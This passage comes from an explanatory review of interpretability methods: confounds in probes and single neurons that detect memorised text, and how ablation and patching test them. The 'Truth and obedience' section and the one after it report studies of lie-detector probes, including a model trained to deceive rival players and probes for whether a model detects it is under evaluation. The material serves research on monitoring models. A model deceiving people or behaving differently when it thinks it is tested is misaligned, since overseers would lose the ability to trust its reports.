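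An edit can also change the target by accident. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but makes the opinion harsher, and a detector of negative sentiment should respond to that. Klein had two language models check each pair without telling them which text was edited, and kept only the pairs that both accepted. They accepted 93% of the edits that changed a person's gender in a biography, but only 41% of the restaurant edits.

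Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. At most 10% of reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled texts got past both judges, but 16% to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion did. Two other language models later rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty. A small shift in the score after negation edits could therefore come from faults in the edits.

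### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein tested two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four pairs of target and confound. For each pair, Klein trained 70 standard probes, using three kinds of linear method, several settings and seven layers. The table shows the range of edit shifts among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. In the training data, ρ was 0.9.

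| Target | Confound | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score of the most sensitive of these probes 83% of the way from one class to the other. The best AUROC for service was 0.966. When food and service sentiment disagreed, the Qwen probes within 0.01 of that best score had AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.69. Only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes met the strict test of equivalence on restaurant reviews, so the exact ranges for those reviews are less certain than the general result.

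Choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably protect against the confound. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and edit shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the model and the pair.

Breaking the correlation in the training data removed most of the systematic effect. At ρ = 0.5, the average shift of near-best probes was within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews, but between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews on Qwen. Scores for individual reviews in that last group often moved in opposite directions, and the median absolute shift for competitive probes was 0.25. Placebo edits produced a median absolute shift of 0.06, but they were also smaller edits.

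A probe can rely on a confound that has no natural connection to the target. Reviewers refer to themselves about as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, while negation is about twice as common in negative reviews. When Klein made both equally correlated with negative sentiment in training, the probes relied more on first-person words (a median shift of 0.12 to 0.17) than on negation (0.05 to 0.06). A feature that memorised passages share only because of how they were collected could therefore distort a probe's scores as much as one that memorised text really tends to have.

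If collecting better training data isn't possible, the conflict measure can help with choosing a probe. It needs labels for the confound on some development texts, but no edits. This table gives the edit shift of the selected probe for Qwen:

| Confound | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict | Chosen by conflict, with "erased" probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
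| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Klein estimated the direction in which the confound shifts activations within each class and removed it before training an erased probe. Choosing by conflict lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.012, or 0.007 when erased probes were available. These drops are small, although a shift of 0.34 on restaurant reviews is still large.

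### Applying the measures to one neuron

Each of Klein's probes combined all the coordinates of a residual stream vector, usually after averaging over tokens, so Klein didn't test single neurons. But the formulas only need a score, and a neuron's activation can serve as one. The researcher should combine tokens the way the detector does, flip the sign if low values indicate the target, and consistently use the value from either before or after the nonlinearity.

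A weak neuron's scores differ little between classes, so dividing by that gap can make a trivial change look like a very large shift. Dividing by the spread of scores among texts with the same T and N avoids this. Klein found that both versions ranked competitive probes similarly.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, applied a related method to all 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on computer code. To find neurons that respond to Python's `for` loop, Wilam compared prompts that contain such a loop with prompts where `for` appears in another role, such as in a comment or a name. The difference between the two averages removes whatever the word contributes by itself. Wilam then states it in units of the neuron's usual spread:

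response = mean of z with the loop − mean of z with only the word, where z = (activation − usual mean) / usual spread

A difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that usually varies by 0.1 and negligible for one that varies by 10. The neuron's usual mean and spread are measured on ordinary code, separately for each kind of token and part of the prompt.

These readings depend on what else is in the prompts. When Wilam reweighted the prompts to change the proportions of their other properties, the readings changed by a median of 2.34 times as much as they did with new prompts drawn from the original mix. The two sets of prompts for `for` also differed in the surrounding code, despite an attempt to match them, as did those for seven other constructs. Anyone who reports a neuron's sensitivity to a confound should therefore also describe the mix of texts.

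### Memorised text and repeated text

Repetition is an obvious confound for a memorisation neuron, since repetition, like memorisation, makes the model confident. The scores below are invented. Each cell has three passages, and "repeated" means the passage has already appeared in the same prompt.

| Neuron A | Repeated | Not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 9, 12, 15 | 5, 8, 11 |
| Unmemorised | 4, 7, 10 | 0, 3, 6 |

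Suppose neuron B scores 5, 8 and 11 on memorised passages and 0, 3 and 6 on unmemorised ones, whether or not the passages are repeated. Suppose also that 90% of the memorised passages in the test set are repeated, perhaps because most are song refrains, compared with 10% of the unmemorised ones.

For neuron A's ordinary AUROC, 81% of the pairs compare a repeated memorised passage with an unrepeated unmemorised one, and the memorised passage always wins. Another 18% compare passages that are both repeated or both unrepeated, and it wins 8 out of 9 times. The remaining 1% compare an unrepeated memorised passage with a repeated unmemorised one, and it wins 6 out of 9 times. The AUROC is therefore

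0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 8/9 + 0.01 × 6/9 = 0.98

The conflict measure uses only the last kind of pair, so it is 6/9, or 0.67. A repeated passage outranks an unrepeated one in 8 of 9 pairs among memorised passages, and in 8 of 9 among unmemorised passages. Leakage is therefore 8/9 − 0.5 = 0.39.

To measure the edit shift, the researcher puts a copy of each unrepeated passage before the original. Suppose this raises neuron A's score by 4 on average. With all four cells weighted equally, memorised passages average 10 and unmemorised ones 5, a gap of 5, so the edit shift is 4/5, or 0.8. As a placebo, the researcher instead adds an unrelated passage of the same length. If that raises the score by 0.5, the placebo shift is 0.5/5, or 0.1, so most of the 0.8 must come from the repetition.

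| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AUROC | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Leakage | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conflict | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Edit shift | 0.8 | 0 |

A search by AUROC would choose neuron A, although A responds to repetition almost as strongly as to memorisation. If half the passages in each group were repeated, A's AUROC would fall to 0.86 and B's would stay at 0.89, so the search would choose B instead.

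Slonski's tests with repeated speeches let us roughly do this calculation for a real detector, though it is a trained probe and not a neuron. At layer 15, the probe's average score was 98.6 on memorised speeches and 0 on unmemorised ones. Putting five exact copies in front of each memorised speech lowered the average to 40.8. Putting five unmemorised speeches in front instead, as a placebo, gave 99.5. Repetition therefore moved the score by 57.8 points, or 59% of the gap between memorised and unmemorised speeches, while the placebo moved it by about 1%.

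Here repetition lowers the score, perhaps because Slonski labelled the added repeated samples as unmemorised. If the set used to choose the neuron had no passages that were both memorised and repeated, the search would have favoured neurons with low activations on any repeated text. Slonski attributes the effect to the model using repetition instead of memory when it can. Including repeated and unrepeated examples of both memorised and unmemorised passages before choosing the neuron would at least prevent the labels from causing the effect.

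### Truth and obedience

Researchers found and then removed a confound in lie detectors: compliance with instructions. Developers train assistants to be honest, and researchers often train lie detectors on data in which a model follows an instruction to state facts or tell the truth. The true answers then also comply with the instructions, so a probe could learn to detect compliance instead of truthfulness.

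*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with arithmetic questions that require a specific answer format. In every example, the right answer breaks the format and the wrong answer follows it, so the AUROC is the conflict measure. For "What is 7+6?", with the answer required in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which means they usually rated the correctly formatted wrong answer as more truthful.

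The exception scored 0.956, but it scored only 0.196 on a more ordinary test of true and false answers. It seems to have done well for the wrong reason, much as the score −N would. The dependence on compliance also varied between models. One probe scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B but 0.032 on Llama.

Von Klinski and colleagues repaired one of the probes by changing its training data, which originally consisted of simple true and false statements about facts such as which country a city is in. The researchers added questions preceded by an instruction to answer wrongly, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" followed by "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" They included both answers and labelled "Yes" as true, although it disobeys the instruction. On Llama, the probe's score on the compliance test rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

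That result was expected, because the new examples set truth against compliance just as the test does. A role-play test is more informative. The researchers told the model to be someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and compared true and false answers under the same instruction. The repaired probe scored 0.976 on Llama, up from 0.885, and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B, up from 0.215. On Llama, leaving the one new topic out of the training data barely changed the improvement, so it probably came from the added instructions to answer wrongly.

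If truth and compliance agree in every training example, the labels can't show which of them the probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026) studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game where a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The prescribed answer matches the true bit with an ally but is its opposite with a rival, so on rival examples any probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

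In a test on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to deceive, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when the model spoke to rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, and it may have been detecting a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the truth. Even so, the first probe's low score was not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth.

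In another part of the study, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

### Confounds that nobody named

Each of these measures requires you to name N, and a good result for one confound isn't evidence about any other. In the invented example, neuron B doesn't respond to repetition, but it might still respond to stock phrasing.

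Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe on Gemma 4 that reads the model's activations while it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" The probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of their confound tests, which covered compliance, how likely the model was to give the answer, and the private beliefs of a character it was playing. But on the role-play test with flat-earthers and similar characters, the probe scored 0.171, far below chance. The researchers conclude that there are probably other confounds they haven't identified.

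More varied training data can make any one confound less likely to accompany the label in every example. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains lie detectors on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, including deception games and false reports about tool use. But even in a large collection, all the examples can share some property that nobody thought to vary.

The wording of a prompt can be such a property. Researchers have built probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested by subtracting its average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of wording and paired them in all 36 ways, keeping the task text identical. On four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between a model's score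 and the logarithm of its size from −0.82 to +0.94. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both fell within the range Noël obtained by changing the wording.

A search for a memorisation neuron involves similar choices, such as what text comes before each passage and where the passage starts. Repeating the search with several versions of each would show whether the same neuron still scores highest, but only for the choices the researcher thought to vary.

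## What changing the neuron's activation can show

A neuron whose output weights are close to zero could detect memorised text perfectly and still have almost no influence on what the model writes. To measure that influence, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the model runs and see whether the model's predictions change.

### Ways to change an activation

| Intervention | What the researcher does |
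|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces the activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average |
| Scaling | Multiplies the activation by a factor, such as 0.5 |
| Patching | Replaces the activation with its value on another text |
| Projection | Removes the part of an activation vector that lies along one direction |

The formula for projection is h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ, where h is the activation vector and ŵ is the direction, scaled to length 1. With h = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the direction is a single neuron's coordinate axis, projection sets that neuron to zero.

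*The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that setting a neuron's activation to zero to turn it off usually puts it outside its normal range. The output may then change only because later layers receive values that never occurred in training. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average avoids the most extreme cases. Another option is to substitute the neuron's values from many other texts, one at a time, and average the effects.

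Zero can also be a poor choice because it is too close to the neuron's existing value. Slonski's neuron 6181 has low values on memorised text. If its value before the nonlinearity is −4 on a memorised token, GeLU turns that into almost exactly 0, so setting the neuron to zero changes almost nothing, even if the neuron is important. If its value on a similar unmemorised speech is 1, GeLU gives 0.84. Patching 0.84 into the memorised speech would be a much better test.

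*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching can test whether a neuron's value is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to restore it. If replacing the neuron's value with its value from an unmemorised passage stops a model reciting a memorised one, the original value was necessary. A value from an intact run is sufficient if copying it into a run where the model has stopped reciting the passage makes the model start again.

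Ablating a neuron and restoring it can give different answers when several neurons do the same job. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the logit of the memorised word, which needs more than 1 to exceed every other word's logit. Ablating one neuron leaves 4, so the model still recites the passage. But if all three are off, restoring any one of them adds 2, which is enough. Each neuron is therefore sufficient on its own, though not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that neither result limits the other without further assumptions. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the neuron.

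A large effect can be misleading too, because the intervention may work by changing a general property such as the model's confidence. Suppose there are only two possible next words and the model always gives its top guess a probability of 95%. An intervention lowers this to 80%. On memorised text, where the top guess is always right, the average loss rises from 0.05 to 0.22. On other text, where the top guess is right 80% of the time, the average loss falls from 0.64 to 0.50, because the correct word now gets a higher probability when the top guess is wrong. A general drop in confidence can therefore look like harm specific to memorised text.

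### Slonski's suppression of memorisation

Slonski used the trained probes to stop Pythia 1B from reciting text. The intervention changes an activation vector a according to

result = a − α(a · ŵ)²ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Squaring the projection makes the change much larger for tokens that the probe strongly associates with memorisation. With α = 0.1, a projection of 1 falls only to 0.9, while a projection of 10 falls to 0. A projection of 20 becomes −20, so too high a strength can push an activation far past zero.

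The best strength may differ between layers and between types of activation, such as the output of a layer and the output of its attention module. Slonski searched for a good combination of strengths with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful settings. The goal was to raise the loss on memorised text to the level of unmemorised text without changing the loss on unmemorised text.

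The search found an intervention that, on Slonski's curated set of similar passages, raised the loss on the memorised ones to about the level of the unmemorised ones, whose loss hardly changed. Before the intervention, the model predicted "nation" with near certainty after "will one day live in a" in Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. Afterwards, its top guesses were "house" (22%), "place" (11%), "world" (6%), "home" (5%) and "city" (4%).

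This example counts against the simplest version of the certainty explanation. If the intervention had only made the model less confident, "nation" would still have been its top prediction. Instead, "nation" dropped out of the top five, and the words that replaced it make sense in the sentence. One example can't show how often this happened, so it would be useful to know how often the memorised word stayed in first place across all the passages.

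A similar intervention on repetition was less precise. It raised the model's loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about three, but also raised its loss on ordinary text somewhat. Slonski attributes the increase on ordinary text to names and common expressions, which often recur there.

Changing what the probes read changed the model's output, so Slonski concludes that the probes detect something that helps cause recitation. Slonski contrasts this with detecting a car by its wheel tracks. The tracks are good evidence that a car was there, but wiping them away doesn't change where it went.

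The experiment shows that moving activations along these directions can suppress recitation. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on what the probes detect, because the search was designed to find strengths that produce this result. With 16 layers and only two types of activation, the search would already have 32 strengths to adjust. Slonski doesn't say whether the passages used for the search were separate from those used to test it, or whether the same search would have failed with random directions. Slonski also doesn't report how the memorisation intervention affected repeated text or the recall of facts, where the model is confident too.

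The result is even weaker evidence about neuron 1857. The neuron supplied the labels for the probes' training data, but the intervention used the probes' own directions, in many layers, and Slonski reports no experiment that changed only the neuron. Its activation could therefore be a by-product with no causal role, even if the probes' directions have one.

### A probe's direction that recitation barely needs

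Rupa and Andy ran a simpler experiment on Pythia-70M and got nearly the opposite result. At the fourth of the model's six layers, where their measure of memorisation was highest, they projected the direction of that layer's probe out of the residual stream. The measure at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model still reproduced the texts.

The average log-probability per token fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats (natural-log units) across the seven memorised texts, and by 0.025 nats on other text. A token's typical probability therefore fell by at most about 11% on memorised text and by about 2.5% on other text. The intervention affected memorised text two to five times as much, but both effects were small. Projecting out random directions for comparison would show whether the difference is meaningful.

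Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separable from the computation that produces the text. This is clearly true of one direction at one layer, but their measure had partly recovered two layers later, so the model still had related information elsewhere and could rebuild some of what they had removed. The model may use the direction without depending on it at that layer, as with the three redundant neurons.

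This may explain much of the difference from Slonski's result. Slonski intervened at many layers, which gave the model less chance to recover, and could push activations well past zero, whereas a projection stops at zero. The models also differed greatly in size. When Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to remove the difference between memorised and control texts along the probe's direction at all six layers, recall fell by 3.25 nats per token. But training can change a model in other ways. Penalising the whole difference between the two groups' activations also reduced recall even more, though it harmed the model's performance on other text much more.

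A detector can also keep flagging text that the model can no longer reproduce. Rupa and Andy trained a small model to recite nine secrets, then edited its weights so that the probability of recalling them fell from 0.978 to less than 0.0001. After the edit, a probe could still separate the memorised prompts from the controls perfectly.

### Separate routes to the probe and the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared what drives a probe's score with what drives the model's next word, using probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B. They used a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the MLP blocks from a small number of active features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the predicted word. Then they ablated the features that contributed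 only to the score, only to the word, or to both.

The table gives the average probe score after each ablation, with the share of prompts on which the top predicted word changed in brackets.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features ablated | Output-only features ablated | Shared features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
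| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Ablating the probe-only features moved every score towards or past zero, but changed the predicted word only for truthfulness. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, except that its truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing and that probe's score hardly moved. A probe can therefore depend on features that have little effect on the model's next word.

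Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the features. The tracing method had already found the probe-only features unimportant for the next word, so ablating them mainly confirms that the tracing was accurate. Ablating the shared features changed both the score and the output, and for truthfulness these features accounted for most of the score.

We might expect more overlap for memorisation than for toxicity, because a text counts as memorised only if the model can produce its next words, whereas a model can detect that a quotation is toxic and still write a neutral word after it. This is a guess, since Palit and colleagues didn't test a memorisation probe, and the small effect on recall that Rupa and Andy found doesn't support it.

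### Memorisation neurons in image models

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) studied single neurons and memorisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that makes images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. It used 500 prompts that make the model reproduce all or part of a training image. The neurons were in the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the image computation, rather than in MLP blocks.

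For each prompt, they looked for neurons whose activation was at least five standard deviations from its average on ordinary prompts. They set these activations to zero and, if the model still seemed to be copying, lowered the cut-off and tried again. Once the copying stopped, they turned the neurons back on one at a time, leaving off only those that had to be off to prevent it.

For prompts that reproduced a whole image, a median of four neurons remained. Setting them to zero reduced the similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, compared with 0.80 when the same number of random neurons from the same layers were set to zero. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. Scaling the neurons down instead left some of the copying, and reversing their sign worked no better than setting them to zero.

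The comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that any small disturbance would stop the copying. The researchers also switched off up to 750 of the neurons they had found and saw no clear loss of quality in images from ordinary prompts. These results are much better evidence that the neurons play a causal role in copying than high accuracy as a detector would be.

It doesn't show that the neurons represent memorisation, however. Two neurons in the first of these layers, numbers 25 and 221, accounted for 17% of the prompts that reproduced a whole image. Hintersdorf and colleagues associate neuron 25 with pictures of people and neuron 221 with podcast covers. Such a neuron might represent the subject of an image and affect copying because reproducing the image requires that subject. If so, a detector based on neuron 221 could flag new podcast covers.

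Another 2024 study, *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, found that searches based on different sets of memorised prompts led to overlapping neurons, and suggested that memorisation occupies a compact and perhaps unique part of the model. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Finding NeMo*, later challenged this view. The researchers removed the neurons or weights that each method had identified, then searched for other inputs that would still produce the image by adjusting the list of numbers that represents the prompt in 50 small steps.

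| Model | Images reproduced from the original prompt | Images reproduced from the adjusted input |
|---|---|---|
| After removing NeMo's neurons | 20% | 99% |
| After removing the other method's weights | 0% | 72% |

To check whether the adjusted inputs simply described the images in enough detail for any capable model to draw them, the researchers applied the same 50 steps to images the model had not memorised. The model reproduced almost none of them, and reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. The memorised images were therefore still in the model, and removing the neurons had only stopped the original prompt from producing them.

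Inputs that led to the same image also produced quite different activations. The two methods disagreed about which weights mattered for a given image. A detector based on one of these neurons could work well on the original prompts but miss the same image when another input produces it.

### Finding the neurons behind a memorised passage

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared methods for finding the MLP neurons responsible for a memorised passage. They first created cases where they knew the answer, by training only the output weights of a random 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons until the model had memorised a new sentence. They then tested whether each method could find those neurons.

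The best method found 82% of the neurons that stored a memorized sentence in Pythia 6.9B when each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in every layer. This method learns an on/off switch for every neuron and is trained to leave as few on as possible while the model still recites the sentence. Ranking neurons by the size of their activation multiplied by the length of their output weights found 60%. When the sentence was spread over 1% of the neurons and each method could select only 1%, the best method found 37% and the ranking found 8%. A strong activation is therefore an unreliable sign that a neuron stores a passage.

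Chang and colleagues then turned to passages that the model had memorised in its original training. They set 0.5% of the neurons in every layer but the lowest to zero and measured how many of the next 48 tokens the model still predicted correctly. These are the changes for Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points:

| How the neurons were chosen | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
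| Learned switches | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Size of activation | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| At random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated gradients add up the prediction's sensitivity to a neuron as the neuron's activation increases from zero to its normal value. All three methods did far better than chance, but none removed only the target passage. In GPT2-XL, removing one postal address often damaged other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have been imprecise, or the model may use some of the same neurons for related passages.

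These results make it less likely that recitation depends on a single neuron. In GPT2-XL, 0.5% of the neurons is about 1,500, and even after the most effective selection was removed, the model still recited over 40% of the target tokens. Removing neurons across many layers disrupted recitation more than removing the same number from one layer, except in one early layer where the damage to other passages was also severe. A neuron that responds to all memorised text might be responding to a shared effect of these many computations. However, the experiments relied on zero ablation, which Chang and colleagues note is only one way to test a neuron's importance.

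### The dispute over knowledge neurons

There is a similar dispute about facts. Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could use integrated gradients to trace a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" to between two and five MLP neurons. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other words.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words, as we would expect if they represented grammatical number. But the change was seldom large enough to alter which word was more probable, and the same was true of the neurons for facts. The patterns the method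 found also partly reflected how often words occur together.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The strength of that conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge, since a pattern linking "Ireland" with "Dublin" could be part of how a model knows that Dublin is Ireland's capital. Their more useful result is that intervening on a neuron can have the intended effect without showing that the researcher's name for the neuron is right.

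The same ambiguity applies to memorisation. If suppressing a neuron makes "hereby" less likely after "Permission is", the neuron may support the recitation of one licence, or it may support legal phrasing in general. A small fall in probability also doesn't mean the model has stopped reciting. If the next word's probability falls from 97% to 80%, the model will usually still produce it.

### Controls for an intervention

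To test whether a model uses a neuron such as 1857 for memorisation, a researcher could patch in its values from matched unmemorised passages and measure how much the loss rises on several kinds of text. These invented results show why testing only memorised and ordinary text is not enough.

| Text | Neuron specific to memorisation | Certainty neuron | Neuron needed for all text |
|---|---|---|---|
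| Memorised speeches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Similar unmemorised speeches | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unmemorised speeches, second copy in the prompt | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| New text full of stock phrases | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The unmemorised speeches reveal the neuron that the model relies on for all text, but they don't distinguish the first two neurons. Distinguishing those two requires testing behaviours that share the suspected confound. A second copy of a speech tests for certainty, and stock phrases test for common wording. Unrelated text, such as computer code or another language, can also reveal damage limited to kinds of text that the speeches don't cover.

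The loss can exaggerate differences between these groups, because the effect of a given change in logits on the loss depends on the model's confidence. Suppose an intervention lowers the right word's logit lead over its only rival by 2. The word's probability falls from 99.8% to 98.2% if the lead was 6, but from 73% to 27% if it was 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends reporting a measure such as the difference in logits alongside the others.

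The researcher should also repeat the intervention on random neurons from the same layer, changing each one's contribution to the residual stream by a similar amount. A random neuron that is nearly always off is a poor comparison because patching it would change almost nothing. If none of 99 suitable random neurons has as large an effect as the chosen one, the p-value is 1/100.

Neurons that correlate with the chosen one need a separate test. Most of the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined had a close substitute, and a memorisation neuron may have one too. If patching the substitute has the same effect, the effect isn't unique to the chosen neuron. If patching either one alone has no effect, the researcher should patch both together, since each may compensate for the other.

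## Trained probes, sparse features and neurons built for the purpose

A researcher whose neuron fails one of these checks can train a probe on many neurons or use a feature from a sparse autoencoder. If they control the model's training, they can also reserve some neurons for memorisation from the start. These options correct different faults, so the choice depends on why the neuron failed.

### What a probe can cancel out

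A probe can subtract one neuron's activation from another's, which a threshold on a single neuron can't do. In an invented example, neuron B tracks only the model's certainty, and neuron A's activation equals B's, plus 1 if the text is memorised.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | 3A + 2B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 3 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Ordinary unmemorised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmemorised, copied from earlier in the prompt | 3 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

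Neuron A can't distinguish memorised text from copied text, but a probe that computes A − B can. Training finds those weights only if the examples include copied text labelled as unmemorised. If the probe is trained on just the first two rows, weights in the ratio 3 to 2 give the widest margin between the groups, and the resulting probe scores copied text higher than memorised text. If it is trained on all three rows, A − B gives the widest margin.

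A probe can therefore correct for a confound if the training data break its link with the label, or if the researcher names it and erases it, as Klein did. But a probe's weights are a poor guide to what each neuron responds to. In this example, neuron B is more active on memorised text than on ordinary text, yet its weight in A − B is negative. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer if copied into a run without that reasoning. They built their direction for changing the model's behaviour from group averages instead of the probes' weights, because a linear classifier's weights also cancel noise.

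Wrong labels are a separate problem, which combining more neurons doesn't solve. Slonski's first probes inherited the mistakes of neuron 1857.

### Training on the model's loss

Slonski tried to correct one of those mistakes, the flagging of disclaimers and calls to action that the model predicted badly. He trained new probes to output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Tokens that counted as unmemorised kept the label 0, and the label for the others depended on the model's loss:

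label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

The label is 1 when the loss is 0, 0.25 when the loss is 1, and 0 when the loss is 2 or more, so it can express degrees of memorisation. In Slonski's example, a model that has fully memorised a passage predicts "provide" with nearly 100% probability, while one that has slightly memorised it gives "provide" 80% and "supply" 10%. The corresponding labels are about 1 and 0.79.

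The average output on the wrongly flagged text fell from 0.91 with the old probe to 0.27 with the new one, while on correctly flagged memorised text it fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. This is a useful improvement, but averages don't show how many errors remain at a given threshold. An average of 0.27 could mean that every token scored 0.27, or that 27% of them still scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

The test also favoured the new probe, because the wrongly flagged passages all had an average loss above 2, and the new labels are 0 for any token with a loss that high. But if neuron 1857 wrongly flags a disclaimer that the model predicts well, the new label is still close to 1, so training on it doesn't teach the new probe to correct the error.

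The new labels also tie the probe more closely to the model's certainty. A token's loss depends on the next word, which the model hasn't processed when it makes its prediction. A probe reading the activations at that point can only estimate the loss, and the model's certainty is a very good basis for that estimate.

Suppose neuron 1857 has flagged two groups of tokens. The model gives its top guess a probability of 90% in the first group and 50% in the second, and its guesses are right at those same rates. When the guess is right, the labels are 0.90 and 0.43. When it is wrong, the label is 0, as long as the correct word had a probability below about 14%. The average labels are then 0.81 and 0.21, so a well-trained probe should score the first group almost four times as high just because the model is more certain. However, tokens that the neuron labelled as unmemorised keep a label of 0 no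 matter how certain the model is.

Another of Slonski's experiments suggests a possible drawback of this change. He inserted a full stop after every word of memorised text, which made the model's predictions much worse. In one phrase, a full stop before "blood" changed the prediction from near-certainty to an even split between "blood" and "sweat". The memorisation probe still detected memorisation, though its output was lower than on the intact text. Like the priming test, this suggests that the probe responds to more than certainty. A probe trained on loss should score such text much lower, because badly predicted text is labelled as unmemorised in its training data.

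It may be better to keep the probe's output and the loss separate. Anyone who can run the probe can also calculate the loss once the next word is known, so they could use the original probe and discard flagged passages with a high loss. This would remove the same errors without training the probe to track certainty.

### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights may be accurate because it has learned the task from its training examples, even if the model's activations don't represent the concept in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be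 tag 12. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag.

They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so the small gain on the real task could easily come from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

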